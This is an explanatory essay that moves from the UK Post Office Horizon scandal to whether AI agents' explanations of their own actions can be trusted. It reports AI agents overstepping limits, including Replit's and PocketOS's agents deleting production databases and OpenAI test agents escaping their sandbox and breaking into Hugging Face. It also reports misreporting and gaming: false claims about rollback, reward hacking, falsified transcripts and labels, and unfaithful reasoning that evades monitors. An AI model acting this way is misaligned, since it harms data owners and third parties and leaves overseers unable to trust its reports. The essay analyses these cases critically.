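The government has moved slowly. In January 2025 the ministry asked for evidence on whether to change the presumption. According to the Expert Witness Institute (2025), the ministry wanted any reform to cover evidence that software generates and exclude evidence that a device merely records. Horizon would be hard to classify this way. It generated the balance, but its list of transactions looked like a record of what people had typed, even though it included the false Dalmellington deliveries.

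Members of the House of Lords tried to go further by amending the Victims and Courts Bill. Their first proposal, in February 2026, would have brought back section 69. The version they debated on 10 March would have abolished the presumption but admitted computer evidence that nobody challenged or could reasonably challenge (Hansard, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). For anything else, the court would have had to be reasonably satisfied that the evidence was reliable. Lord Arbuthnot, who has campaigned for subpostmasters for more than a decade, said the minister seemed determined to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules instead. He also quoted her letter about stricter rules abroad, including Germany's, where a computer system must meet formal test protocols before a court can rely on its output. The peers withdrew the amendment.

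The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes the rules, approved a draft on 1 May, with adjustments, for ministers to discuss with the peers. Its *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) record its worry about "potentially severe consequences" if someone had to prove in every case that a computer had worked. This worry is reasonable, since almost every prosecution now involves computer records, but the March amendment had largely addressed it by requiring proof only after a reasonable challenge. The committee's draft was also narrower than the amendment. Its *1 May 2026 agenda* (2026) describes the draft as encouraging compliance with existing conditions for admitting evidence, which would leave the presumption in place.

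New rules made on 29 June did not amend the part on hearsay, where the computer rule belongs. In September the ministry still listed its request for evidence only as closed, so the presumption apparently still applied in autumn 2026.

In the March debate, according to Hansard, Baroness Kidron asked how people harmed by a computer error could make their case without proper access to the system that produced the evidence. Abolishing the presumption would not solve this problem. If a court requires the accused to raise a reasonable challenge, it also needs to give them enough of the error records to do so.

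### Why the Post Office trusted Horizon

Most of Horizon's calculations were correct. It handled millions of transactions a day, and the Post Office had public money to protect from staff who did sometimes steal. In its written opening for the 2019 trial, the Post Office called Horizon's robustness the critical question and argued about how likely bugs were and how far they had spread. *Foundation Report*, by the Post Office's expert witness Robert Worden and his colleague Emery, describes the system's defences, including ways to detect users' errors, financial audits and reconciliation of Horizon's figures with other records. Worden also calculated that a bug was very unlikely to have affected a given branch's accounts in a given month.

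Even if that was true, anyone deciding whether to prosecute had to compare how often bugs caused unexplained shortfalls with how often theft did, and the overall error rate could not settle that. Suppose a fault corrupts only one set of monthly accounts in 10,000. A network of 12,000 branches would still produce about 14 corrupted sets a year. If most appeared as unexplained shortfalls, they could account for a fair number of the 50 or so convictions in an average year, even though 99.99 per cent of accounts would be correct. The error rate was a particularly poor guide when a subpostmaster had reported the problem herself, since thieves have little reason to do so.

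The Post Office also treated its victories in court as evidence that Horizon worked. After Misra's conviction, one of its lawyers wrote that he hoped the case would deter others from joining the "Horizon bashing bandwagon". But a conviction obtained without the error records is weak evidence of what those records contained. Each victory made the next defendant's complaint seem less plausible.

In August 2010, a Post Office manager named Rod Ismay wrote a report defending Horizon. He advised against an independent review. He wrote that the Post Office would have to disclose a review in court, and that if people thought the Post Office doubted its own systems, it would have to stop all its criminal prosecutions. Ismay later told the public inquiry that his managers had asked him only for the reasons to be confident. The risk to the prosecutions was real, but it was a reason to want the review,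 because if doubt about Horizon would stop every case, then every case depended on Horizon being right.

Weeks later, staff from the Post Office and Fujitsu met about a new bug, the "receipts and payments mismatch". If a user cancelled the end of a trading period and then moved on to a shorter accounting period in the same session, a discrepancy vanished from the branch's screen but stayed in the Post Office's central accounts, so the branch thought it had balanced. The High Court's *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (2019) dates most incidents to between August and October 2010. The note of the meeting recorded concerns that news of the bug could reduce branches' confidence in Horizon and affect court cases in which they disputed its data. It also listed the option of having Fujitsu write a correcting entry into the branches' accounts, with the caveat that this might look like tampering.

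Misra's trial began in October, and the jury was not told about the bug. The bug could not have caused her shortfall, which arose on an earlier version of Horizon. But it was good evidence against the general claim that Horizon's figures could be trusted, and the note shows that people at both organisations understood that it mattered to disputes like hers.

The evidence at the 2019 trial was much fuller. Jason Coyne, the subpostmasters' expert, examined thousands of Fujitsu's error records, and a former Fujitsu engineer, Richard Roll, described how staff had changed branch accounts remotely. The Post Office had long denied that this was possible. Coyne and the Post Office's expert, Robert Worden, eventually agreed that there was strong evidence of between 12 and 29 bugs that had caused lasting discrepancies in branch accounts.

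The High Court (2019) found that the original Horizon was "not remotely robust", that its 2010 replacement also had many bugs, and that the version in use by the time of the trial was far better. It also found that Fujitsu could alter branch accounts without the subpostmaster knowing. Mr Justice Fraser compared the Post Office's denials to maintaining that the earth is flat. The findings established that bugs could have caused shortfalls like the claimants' and sometimes did, but not what caused each person's shortfall, which may never be known in old cases where records are lost or incomplete.

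### What Second Sight found

In 2012, under pressure from campaigners and Members of Parliament, the Post Office eventually appointed Second Sight, a small outside firm of forensic accountants, to review subpostmasters' complaints.

Second Sight said in its interim report of July 2013 that it had so far found no evidence of system-wide problems with the software. The Post Office quoted this for years. But the same report disclosed two bugs that had affected 76 branches. One was the receipts and payments mismatch. The Post Office had learned about the other only when it recurred after a year and a subpostmaster reported an unexplained shortfall. Neither bug had affected the whole network, so the report was consistent, but a bug in a single branch could still leave its subpostmaster with a false debt. Second Sight also found that Post Office investigators had tended to look for evidence of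 false accounting instead of the root cause of a shortfall.

The report prompted Simon Clarke, a barrister advising the Post Office, to write privately a week later that the Fujitsu engineer Gareth Jenkins had known about bugs and failed to mention them when he gave expert evidence. Clarke concluded that Jenkins had broken his duty to the courts. Jenkins, who had testified against Misra, later told the inquiry that nobody had properly explained that duty to him. The Post Office stopped using him as a witness, but lawyers for the convicted subpostmasters did not receive Clarke's advice until 2020.

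Second Sight went on to examine individual cases for a mediation scheme, and it disagreed with the Post Office over which records it could see. It asked for the Post Office's full prosecution files, which would have shown what investigators knew when they brought charges. The Post Office offered mainly documents that had already been available in court, citing legal privilege and arguing that criminal cases were outside Second Sight's expertise. Second Sight also asked for emails about whether Fujitsu could alter branch accounts, and for details of the Post Office's suspense accounts, where it held money it could not match to a transaction.

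The suspense accounts could have provided a particularly good test of whether shortfalls were real. If a subpostmaster pays £10,000 to cover a loss that never happened, the Post Office gains £10,000, and its books should show an unexplained surplus. If a thief took the money, the repayment only replaces what was stolen. Matching surpluses to branch shortfalls would have been laborious, and some errors might have cancelled out, but nobody would have needed to find a bug in the code.

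The Post Office ended Second Sight's contract in March 2015, shortly before the firm was due to deliver its final report. Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council* says that the Post Office closed the mediation scheme at around the same time. The report reached applicants in April and concluded that Horizon could be systemically flawed from a user's point of view, but the Post Office rejected the report. Second Sight's accountants reached their own conclusions, but the Post Office paid them, controlled the evidence and could dismiss them. The court had the power to order disclosure, and it later obtained much of what Second Sight could not. Outside investigators of AI companies have also faced limits on their access.

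### The Williams inquiry

Sir Wyn Williams, a retired judge, has led a public inquiry into the scandal since 2020. It became statutory in 2021, which gave him legal power to demand documents and testimony. But Jane MacLeod, the Post Office's chief lawyer from 2015 to 2019, did not give oral evidence. She lives in Australia, and he had no adequate means of compelling her.

He published the first volume of his final report in July 2025. It covers the harm to subpostmasters and their families, compensation, and what the Post Office knew. Neighbourhood Retailer's *Official inquiry finds Post Office scandal had "disastrous impact on victims"* reports that he found senior and more junior employees "knew or at the least should have known" that Horizon was capable of error. The Post Office nevertheless "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate" (quoted in Payne, 2025, *Post Office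 bosses ‘maintained fiction’ Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes*). This goes further than the 2019 judgment's findings about the software, because it means people inside the organisation had reason to doubt the explanation they were giving to courts.

The volume does not establish which of them believed it. "Should have known" covers both a manager who never asked and one who concealed the answer. Williams plans to trace the decisions in five more volumes. In July 2026, he was still sending warning letters to the people he intended to criticise, and publication was "some months away" (Williams, 2026, *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*). Police are investigating separately. Computer Weekly's *Sir Alan Bates questions UK government commitment to Post Office criminal investigation* reported that detectives had interviewed 13 of 53 people of interest and hoped to send files to prosecutors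 by early 2028, but might need up to five years longer without more staff.

In the Post Office's *We apologise unreservedly*, its chair, Nigel Railton, apologises and says that it "did not listen to postmasters". Campaigners doubt that its habits have changed entirely. Some subpostmasters' convictions rest on Capture, an older accounting program, and the first of these cases has gone to the Court of Appeal. Lord Beamish told the Lords in March 2026 that the Post Office had once claimed to have no information about Capture, but was now opposing the appeal. The convicted woman has died, and her elderly husband is waiting for the result.

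## AI systems that explain their own behaviour

Horizon could report a shortfall, but nobody could ask it for an explanation. An AI agent, a language model that has tools and acts over many steps with little human direction, will give one immediately in fluent English. When an agent does damage, its owner often asks it early on to explain what happened, and news outlets may quote the reply as a confession. This happened in July 2025 and again in April 2026, and both times other evidence was available to compare with the agent's account.

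### Replit's agent and the database that came back

Replit's service lets people build software by telling an AI agent what they want. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs a business for software founders called SaaStr, had been using it for several days when the agent deleted his live database. He had declared a code freeze, so the agent should have changed nothing without his permission.

The agent's account of the missing data changed. According to Hackaday (2025), it first reported that the database appeared empty and that "something happened between then and now that cleared the data". It then wrote that it had run the command itself, against Lemkin's instructions. When he pressed it, it said it had "panicked", according to Tom's Hardware. It also told him that Replit's rollback feature, which returns a project to an earlier state, could not restore the database.

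In a post quoted by Fortune (2025), Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted the data. The agent's claim that rollback would not work was false. Lemkin wrote in a post reproduced by LatestLY that "Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work". He could have learned this sooner because, as The Stack pointed out, Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback that covered database changes. Hackaday repeated the agent's claim about rollback as a fact about the product. The agent's claim that it panicked is what a person might say after such a mistake, and no one could confirm it from a log.

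The agent wrongly told the owner that rollback could not restore his data. TechTarget quotes Masad as saying that the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs". This explanation comes from the company that built the agent, but it is more plausible than the apparent cover-up described by Tom's Hardware, because telling the owner that his data was gone for good made the damage look worse. Replit could test Masad's explanation by asking the agent the same question many times, with and without the documents. If the missing documents were to blame, the false answer should mostly disappear when the agent has them.

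SaaStr drew the practical lesson that companies need recovery procedures that do not depend on what an AI system knows.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes booking software for car rental firms. Its founder, Jer Crane, published a long account of what happened on Friday 24 April 2026, titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. According to Crane, it was working in staging, a test copy of the company's systems, when a login detail didn't match. It found an access token, which works like a password, in an unrelated file and used it to send one command to Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. The command deleted the storage volume that held the production database, the live one that customers relied on. Crane says this took nine seconds.

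Crane asked the agent why it had done it. The agent replied that it had guessed that "deleting a staging volume via the API would be scoped to staging only" (the API is the interface programs use to send commands to Railway). It said it had not checked this or read Railway's documentation, and it listed the rules it had broken. Crane presented the reply as "the agent on the record, in writing".

Railway published its own account, so readers could check parts of Crane's. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab confirmed the command, which he and Crane both quoted, and said that Railway had since recovered the data.

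| Statement | Made by | Evidence for or against it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's command deleted the volume | Crane and Abdelwahab | Both print the command |
| Nobody had asked for a deletion | The agent and Crane | The transcript can settle it |
| The agent had not read Railway's documentation | The agent | The transcript can largely settle it |
| The agent had guessed that only staging was at risk | The agent | Its own later statement |
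| The newest recoverable backup was three months old | Crane | Railway later recovered the data from elsewhere |

The transcript records an agent's messages, reasoning text and tool calls during a run. Crane quoted only what the agent wrote after the deletion. If the agent had written about staging just before it sent the command, that passage would be much better evidence that it had guessed than a later answer to "why did you do it?"

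The agent's reply also didn't explain why one bad guess did so much damage. Railway's website delayed every deletion by 48 hours so that customers could change their minds, but its API deleted data immediately. Another customer had already lost a volume on 13 April, and in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* a Railway employee explained that the delay covered only the website. Railway has since extended the delay to the API. If the API had had that delay on 24 April, PocketOS could probably have cancelled the deletion in time.

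Crane and Railway disagree about the token. Crane wrote that every Railway token had complete access and that customers could not limit it. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, but conceded that Railway's setup process did not make the right choice obvious. Each side had reason to stress the other's part in the accident, and the agent's confession suited both fairly well. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, observes that the agent broke its written rules but never exceeded the access it had. To explain why it had that access, an investigator has to look at people's earlier decisions, which the agent may have no record of.

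### How a model produces an explanation

A language model generates text by repeatedly computing which piece is likely to come next. When someone asks an agent why it deleted a database, the model receives the earlier messages, commands and results, followed by the question, and generates a likely reply. Its training text included many apologies and accident reports written by people, so it can easily write that it guessed, did not read the manual and is sorry.

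The blog AI Weirdness shows that an AI system can give an account of its own behaviour that has no basis in fact. Its author told ChatGPT that it had urged her, in a conversation the month before, to hire a giraffe as chief executive. ChatGPT apologised for the advice, although no such conversation had taken place.

The wording around the question can also affect the explanation. Goedecke points out in *Do not yell at the language model* that Lemkin berated Replit's agent and told it to write a grovelling apology letter to Replit's support staff. In a conversation like that, a guilty reply is the likely continuation whatever the cause was. The PocketOS agent began its reply by quoting an instruction never to guess, apparently one of the project's own rules, and then described the deletion as a series of guesses. That description may be accurate, but the rule was already in the text the model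 was continuing and would have made any explanation more likely to cite guessing.

When a model reads a transcript to explain what it did, it produces internal activity for each word. If neither the model nor the text has changed, this activity should closely match the activity when it acted, so some trace of the real cause could influence its answer. But ordinary training does little to encourage the model to use that trace, because the people and programs that score its replies usually see only the text, and a plausible guess scores as well as a true report. In long runs, the software may also have shortened or dropped older text, which removes part of the trace.

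### Planted hints and mental arithmetic

Many models also write reasoning text, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. It seems better evidence than a later explanation because the model can use it in reaching the answer. Researchers ask how faithful it is, meaning how closely the stated reasons match what produced the output.

Researchers can test whether a model explains its behaviour accurately by planting a cause themselves. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions preceded by a few solved examples. In one version, they arranged the examples so that the right answer was always (A). Biases of this kind cut the models' accuracy by as much as 36 per cent on a set of 13 tasks. In their written explanations, the models supported the wrong answers with reasons drawn from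 the questions themselves. The researchers read 426 of these explanations, and only one mentioned the bias. The shoppers in Nisbett and Wilson's study likewise never mentioned the position of the stockings as a reason for their choice.

Those models lacked the long training in step-by-step reasoning that later ones received. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar test on two models that had it, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. They asked each question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one option, or an answer embedded in the question's formatting. They kept the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer, because the hint had probably caused the switch. Claude's chain of thought mentioned using the hint in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek's in 39 per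 cent.

The same researchers trained models in six environments where a flaw let the models score points with wrong answers. The models learned to exploit it on more than 99 per cent of the questions, but in five of the six environments they mentioned it less than 2 per cent of the time.

Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for contradictions on standard test questions, such as a model giving the same answer to two logically opposed questions and defending it with different reasoning each time. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful, but not entirely so. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an earlier comparison in which reasoning models were substantially more faithful than ordinary ones, but that comparison used only one kind of hint, which tested whether the model would agree with the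 user.

Lanham and colleagues altered models' reasoning text by cutting it short or inserting errors, and *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) reports that models could still reach the correct answer. In those cases, the answer probably did not depend entirely on the written steps. The same paper cites an objection by Parcalabescu and Frank that such tests measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other, not how the model works internally.

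In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic examined the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out that it must end in 5, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, then adding the tens. It had apparently learned to explain addition from people who add differently than it does. Because the answer was right, checking only the sum would have given no reason to doubt the explanation.

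These results don't show how often ordinary explanations are wrong. The researchers picked hints that a model could follow without writing anything down, so the hints were easy to leave out of an explanation. Von Arx, Deng and colleagues at METR, an organisation that tests AI models, argued in 2025 that the chain of thought can be very informative despite such findings, because a model working on a hard problem has to write out more of its reasoning.

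### Can a model detect its own internal activity?

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), which Anthropic first published in October 2025, reports some of the best evidence that self-reports can rest on more than guesswork. The researchers identified a pattern of internal activity associated with a concept, such as text in capital letters, and added it to a model's activity during an unrelated conversation. They had told the model that they might inject "thoughts", and asked whether it noticed one. They knew the right answer because they had injected the concept themselves.

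Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes reported an injection and named the concept correctly. It did so before it had written anything that could have revealed the concept, so it was not inferring the concept from its own output. Anthropic's summary of the work put the success rate at about 20 per cent with the best injection method. In control trials with no injection, the released Claude models almost never claimed to notice one.

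Those two figures make a "yes" much more informative than a "no". Suppose researchers inject a concept in 100 trials and nothing in another 100, and the model detects a fifth of the injections with no false alarms. All 20 of its reports of an injection are correct, but 80 of its 180 denials are wrong. A follow-up study, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), tells the model that half the trials are controls with no injection, and scores noticing an injection separately from naming the right concept.

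Even the successful reports may include invented details. Opus 4.1 described one injected concept as "overly intense", and *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* cautions that such details may be embellishments that the prompt encouraged.

Another Anthropic experiment comes closer to asking an agent why it acted. Researchers inserted an irrelevant word, "bread", into the model's response and asked whether it had meant to say it. The model normally called the word an accident. When they also inserted the concept of bread into its internal activity from before the word appeared, the model tended to accept the word as its own and offer a reason for it. The model was apparently checking its earlier activity to decide whether it had intended the word, which is a real form of self-knowledge, but it made up the reason it gave.

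### Training models to report misconduct

OpenAI has tried to make self-reports more reliable by changing what training rewards. Its *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that writes a second message, the "confession", after its main answer. The model uses the confession to list the instructions it should have followed, assess whether it followed each one, and note anything it was unsure about. A separate model scores the confession only for honesty, and the score doesn't affect the reward for the main answer, so the model gains nothing in training by hiding a broken rule.

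In one example, a user asked for a letter in which sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model didn't do this, but wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence as though it had. In its confession, it then wrote that it had not met the requirement.

On tests designed to provoke misconduct, the rate of false negatives, where the model broke an instruction and did not confess, averaged 4.4 per cent. OpenAI's post doesn't make clear whether this is a share of all answers or only of those that broke an instruction. If it is a share of all answers, and a quarter of them broke an instruction, the model failed to confess to nearly 18 per cent of its violations. The model also sometimes confessed to violations it had not committed, but the post gives no average rate for these false confessions.

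In a further, encouraging experiment, OpenAI deliberately trained a model with a weak judge. The model learned to fool the judge in its main answers, but its confessions became more accurate during the same training, even though the same judge scored them. OpenAI thinks this is because telling the truth with evidence is usually easier than inventing a story that will convince a judge. The company calls the work a proof of concept and did not try it at large scale.

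When confessions failed, it was mostly because the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not realised it had made a mistake. Replit's agent may not have realised it was wrong when it said rollback was impossible, and rewarding honesty would not have given it the missing fact. A confession is also mainly a report of what happened, and can leave the cause open. The PocketOS agent, with no special training, correctly stated that it had deleted the volume without permission, but that statement did not establish why.

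Without such training, even reports of plain fact can be unreliable. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released that September, includes coding tasks chosen to tempt a model into false reports, such as claiming to have run a check it never ran. When both models reasoned at full effort, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra. In a separate test by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol.

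That is a very large improvement, but asking Astra about the falsified labels did not always expose them. When answering some follow-up questions, it repeated the false claims to a human or held back a correction. Apollo also warned against reading much into the low rate, because Astra often mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a test.

### Reading the reasoning as it happens

A developer can also have a second model, called a monitor, read an agent's chain of thought while the agent works. The developer then doesn't have to ask the agent anything, and the monitor needs only enough evidence to notice that something is wrong, not a complete explanation.

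OpenAI tests how well a monitor can answer questions about what another model did by comparing its answers with the known facts. In one type of test, the researchers add a hint and ask the monitor whether it influenced the model's answer. In another, they ask whether a coding model was trying to cheat. OpenAI reports that monitors with access to the chain of thought do substantially better than those that see only actions and final answers, and that longer reasoning generally helps them.

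But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra on 3 September, says that Astra's "monitorability has decreased" compared with GPT-5.6 Sol, and that its chain of thought is less likely to contain incriminating information. Most of the gap arises because Astra writes less reasoning, and sometimes none. On two kinds of test, it was still harder to monitor when the researchers compared reasoning of similar length. In one, about health questions, adding a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning appeared to justify them independently of that opinion. Chen and colleagues had found much the same in far weaker models.

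Astra's final answers, however, acknowledged the patient's opinion more often than Sol's did, so a monitor that saw only the answers did better with Astra on that test. Some of the evidence about the newer model's reasons has moved into its final answers, so it would be too simple to call the model less honest about them.

OpenAI adds that its more worrying findings come largely from tests in which it told Astra to evade the monitor, and that it has seen no sign of Astra hiding its reasoning in ordinary, unrelated text. If models cannot hide reasoning this way, they should still produce readable reasoning on hard tasks. But this protection weakens as models become able to do more without writing anything, and OpenAI says Astra can do much more this way than its predecessors. Gizmodo notes that several OpenAI researchers put their names to a 2025 paper that called this kind of monitoring valuable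 but "fragile".

OpenAI's admission is fairly credible because it was announcing a product and had reason to prefer the opposite result. In the same document, OpenAI also states that Astra is better aligned than Sol, meaning that Astra acts more as its developers intend. That claim deserves more checking because OpenAI had reason to want it to be true.

### Testing the PocketOS agent's account

Tool logs are the easiest way to check an agent's account. They are most reliable when another system keeps them, as Railway presumably did for its API, because the agent then cannot edit them. A log can show that a claimed test never ran, and it can rule out a file's contents as an influence if the agent never opened the file. However, it cannot show that a file the agent did open was the reason for what it did next.

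To test an agent's explanation of its behaviour, an investigator can change the supposed cause and run the agent again. The PocketOS agent said, in effect, that it deleted the volume because it thought the volume was separate from production. But it may have been ready to delete any volume in its way and added that reason afterwards. These two explanations predict different behaviour if the agent learns beforehand that production uses the same volume.

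The investigator would work through it like this:

1. Recover the transcript up to the moment before the agent decided to delete the volume, and check that nothing in it had already linked the volume to production. If something had, the agent's account is in trouble before the test begins.
2. Build a copy of the environment with dummy data and a fake version of Railway's API, which records a delete command without carrying it out.
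3. Continue the run 100 times from that point without changing anything. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the agent will not do the same thing every time.
4. Do it another 100 times with one line added to the information the agent reads, saying that production uses this volume.
5. Do it 100 times more with an added line about something irrelevant, such as the volume's location, in case any extra line alters the agent's behaviour.

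With invented numbers, the results might look like this:

| What the agent reads | Deletions if its account is right | Deletions if it would have deleted anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 20 | 20 |
| Added line about production | 2 | 18 |
| Added line about location | 19 | 19 |

A drop from 20 to 18 could easily be chance, but a drop from 20 to 2 is much too large for that, and the investigator could conclude from it that knowing about production would usually have stopped the deletion. She still could not say that the agent had "guessed", because an agent that never considered the question would produce the same pattern. The agent's reasoning just before the command, if anyone kept it, might help to show whether it guessed or never considered the question.

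Reruns can also mislead if two causes were each enough to produce the act, because removing just one would change nothing. Rare behaviour also takes many reruns to study. If the agent deleted the volume in one run in 1,000, the investigator would need about 20,000 runs to see 20 deletions.

Developers already rerun agents' work on a large scale, though for a different purpose. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff's past work and had Astra produce the next turn of each unchanged conversation, while another model imitated the tools well but imperfectly. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6 per cent of these reruns, compared with 0.76 per cent in the original work, which several different models had done. An agent that suspects a test may be more careful than it was during the original incident, so an investigator should check that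 the unchanged reruns still reproduce the deletion before drawing conclusions from the changed ones.

Researchers could also search inside the model for activity connected with production at the moment of the command, then suppress or strengthen it and see whether the deletion still happens. This comes closest to testing the stated cause directly, but the methods are immature. Anthropic said in 2025 that its tracing gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts it had tried, and most of those were far shorter than an agent's transcript.

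PocketOS could have checked the logs itself and, with Cursor's help, attempted the reruns. It could not have inspected the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.6, because Anthropic does not release the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone outside Anthropic would have to ask the company for that evidence.

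## OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face break-in, 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 1,200 agents had been sending one another messages. Many of their transcripts ran to millions of words, and some agents had falsified parts of theirs. This made the break-in harder to investigate than the PocketOS deletion, which involved one agent, one command and one transcript. OpenAI had built the agents, set up the test and kept most of the records, so outsiders largely depended on the company for evidence about the cause.

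### From an impossible test to Hugging Face's servers

The test was called ExploitGym. In each task, the agent must use a given weakness in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden string, the "flag". OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking to measure its models' full ability. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers with no direct internet access, but they could install software through an internal package store called Artifactory.

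Many of the tasks were impossible because the named weakness did not lead to the flag. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident.

On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task left a message in Artifactory asking other agents for help, and others found it and replied. Agents also got around the block on internet access. On 10 July, one of them found working Hugging Face credentials that people had exposed online, and shared them. The next day, agents began running commands on Hugging Face's servers. According to OpenAI's technical report, they had run code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories by the time Hugging Face shut them out on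 13 July.

### How OpenAI learned that it was responsible

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributes the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system. The company reconstructed the attack by using an AI model to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. It did not know which model powered the agents, but suggested it was either a commercial model whose restrictions someone had bypassed or a freely downloadable model with no restrictions.

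That list left out the true explanation, that a developer's own models had gotten out of a test. The omission was fairly harmless, because Hugging Face admitted that it did not know, and it needed to close the hole and replace the stolen credentials whoever was responsible. It also reported the break-in to law enforcement.

On 17 July OpenAI, which did not yet suspect its own agents, contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later a security alert led OpenAI's staff to agents that were attacking the company's own research systems. Staff found Hugging Face credentials among the files those agents had stored on an outside account, and told Hugging Face on 20 July. OpenAI then asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and learned that it already had, which Willison (2026) picks out as his favourite detail in *Now we have a timeline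 of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

Hugging Face's records also contained the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same outside account. The two companies had collected their evidence separately, and so many matches would be very hard to explain if they had been looking at different attacks. They could establish who had done it without relying on an agent's account of itself.

### OpenAI's first account

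On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) published findings that it called preliminary. It said the models had broken in "to obtain test solutions directly" from Hugging Face's production database. It added that "all evidence suggests" the models were "hyperfocused" on finding a solution for ExploitGym.

That was a natural explanation, since models often cheat on tests by looking up answers. But someone who knew only that the models were taking a test and had broken into a place that stores test data would guess the same thing. The observers in the Nisbett and Bellows experiment made their predictions in much the same way. OpenAI had more information, but it had been investigating for only two days, and "all evidence" was a strong phrase to use about motive.

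The post also said OpenAI's security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". This was true, but the alert came six days after Hugging Face shut the agents out and three days after it announced the attack. The post did not mention the agents' message board or the warnings OpenAI had received before July.

A week later, Fortune (2026) repeated that the agents had been looking for answers and suggested that they might not have considered this cheating. It quoted Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who had helped write the company's technical account, as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things". His description fits the cautious way the agents explored Hugging Face's systems, but it does not show whether they recognised that they should not have been there.

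### A repair that lasted a day

In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI traced the problem to May, when agents in training runs started leaving notes for one another in Artifactory. The first note was a request for a missing file. Late that month, an internal team saw an agent using Artifactory this way and accessing the internet without permission.

On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator access to Artifactory. The next day a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to the test and saw that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. The run continued until 4 July, when the agents' heavy use made Artifactory fail. Responders did not discover until then that the agents had taken it over. OpenAI blocked the route they had used, removed the shared credentials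 and rebuilt Artifactory, which happened to erase the message board. OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July.

By late the next afternoon, agents were leaving each other messages using a different method, and they soon reached the internet through a different flaw.

Like AECL's work on the Therac-25's microswitches, OpenAI's repair corrected a real weakness. The agents had used that weakness to get in, whereas AECL never established that the microswitches had caused the Hamilton accident. But agents kept looking for ways around the restrictions because they had tasks they could not solve, and closing one route did not change that. Unlike at Hamilton, evidence that the repair had failed appeared within about a day, but no one saw it because the company was not running its usual monitoring of agents' reasoning on these tests.

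OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July response were not aware of the message board or its significance. Yet its own responders had identified the board on 27 June, so the leaders either had not heard about it or had not understood its importance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as missing several warning signs and failing to act on them.

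### What the outside investigators could see

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to examine how the agents had behaved. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra came from METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, joined them under contract. They agreed terms with OpenAI on 29 July and spent six days at its offices over three visits. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) came out on the same day as OpenAI's technical report.

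They had seven questions to answer:

1. Which models took part, and did OpenAI intend to release them?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did the agents do, in what order?
4. How did they reason, and how did that change?
5. Did they try to conceal what they were doing?
6. Did they collaborate?
7. Did the nature of the test contribute? (OpenAI asked for this one.)

OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives 7 to 13 July, which is close to what the investigators could examine, because they saw only one transcript from before OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory.

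The investigators' main evidence was about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' chains of thought, and a copy of the message board, which contained more than 70,000 messages and files. They also spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers. They could request data but not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not run the internal research model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had cut off access to it after the incident, including, the company said, for its own researchers. They therefore could not test a suspected cause by changing it and running the same agent again.

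OpenAI did not pay the investigators, but it gave them roughly $400,000 worth of free use of its models. It commented on their drafts and had the right to remove any non-public information from their report. It also limited them to 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, so they had to paraphrase others. The investigators say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they point it out.

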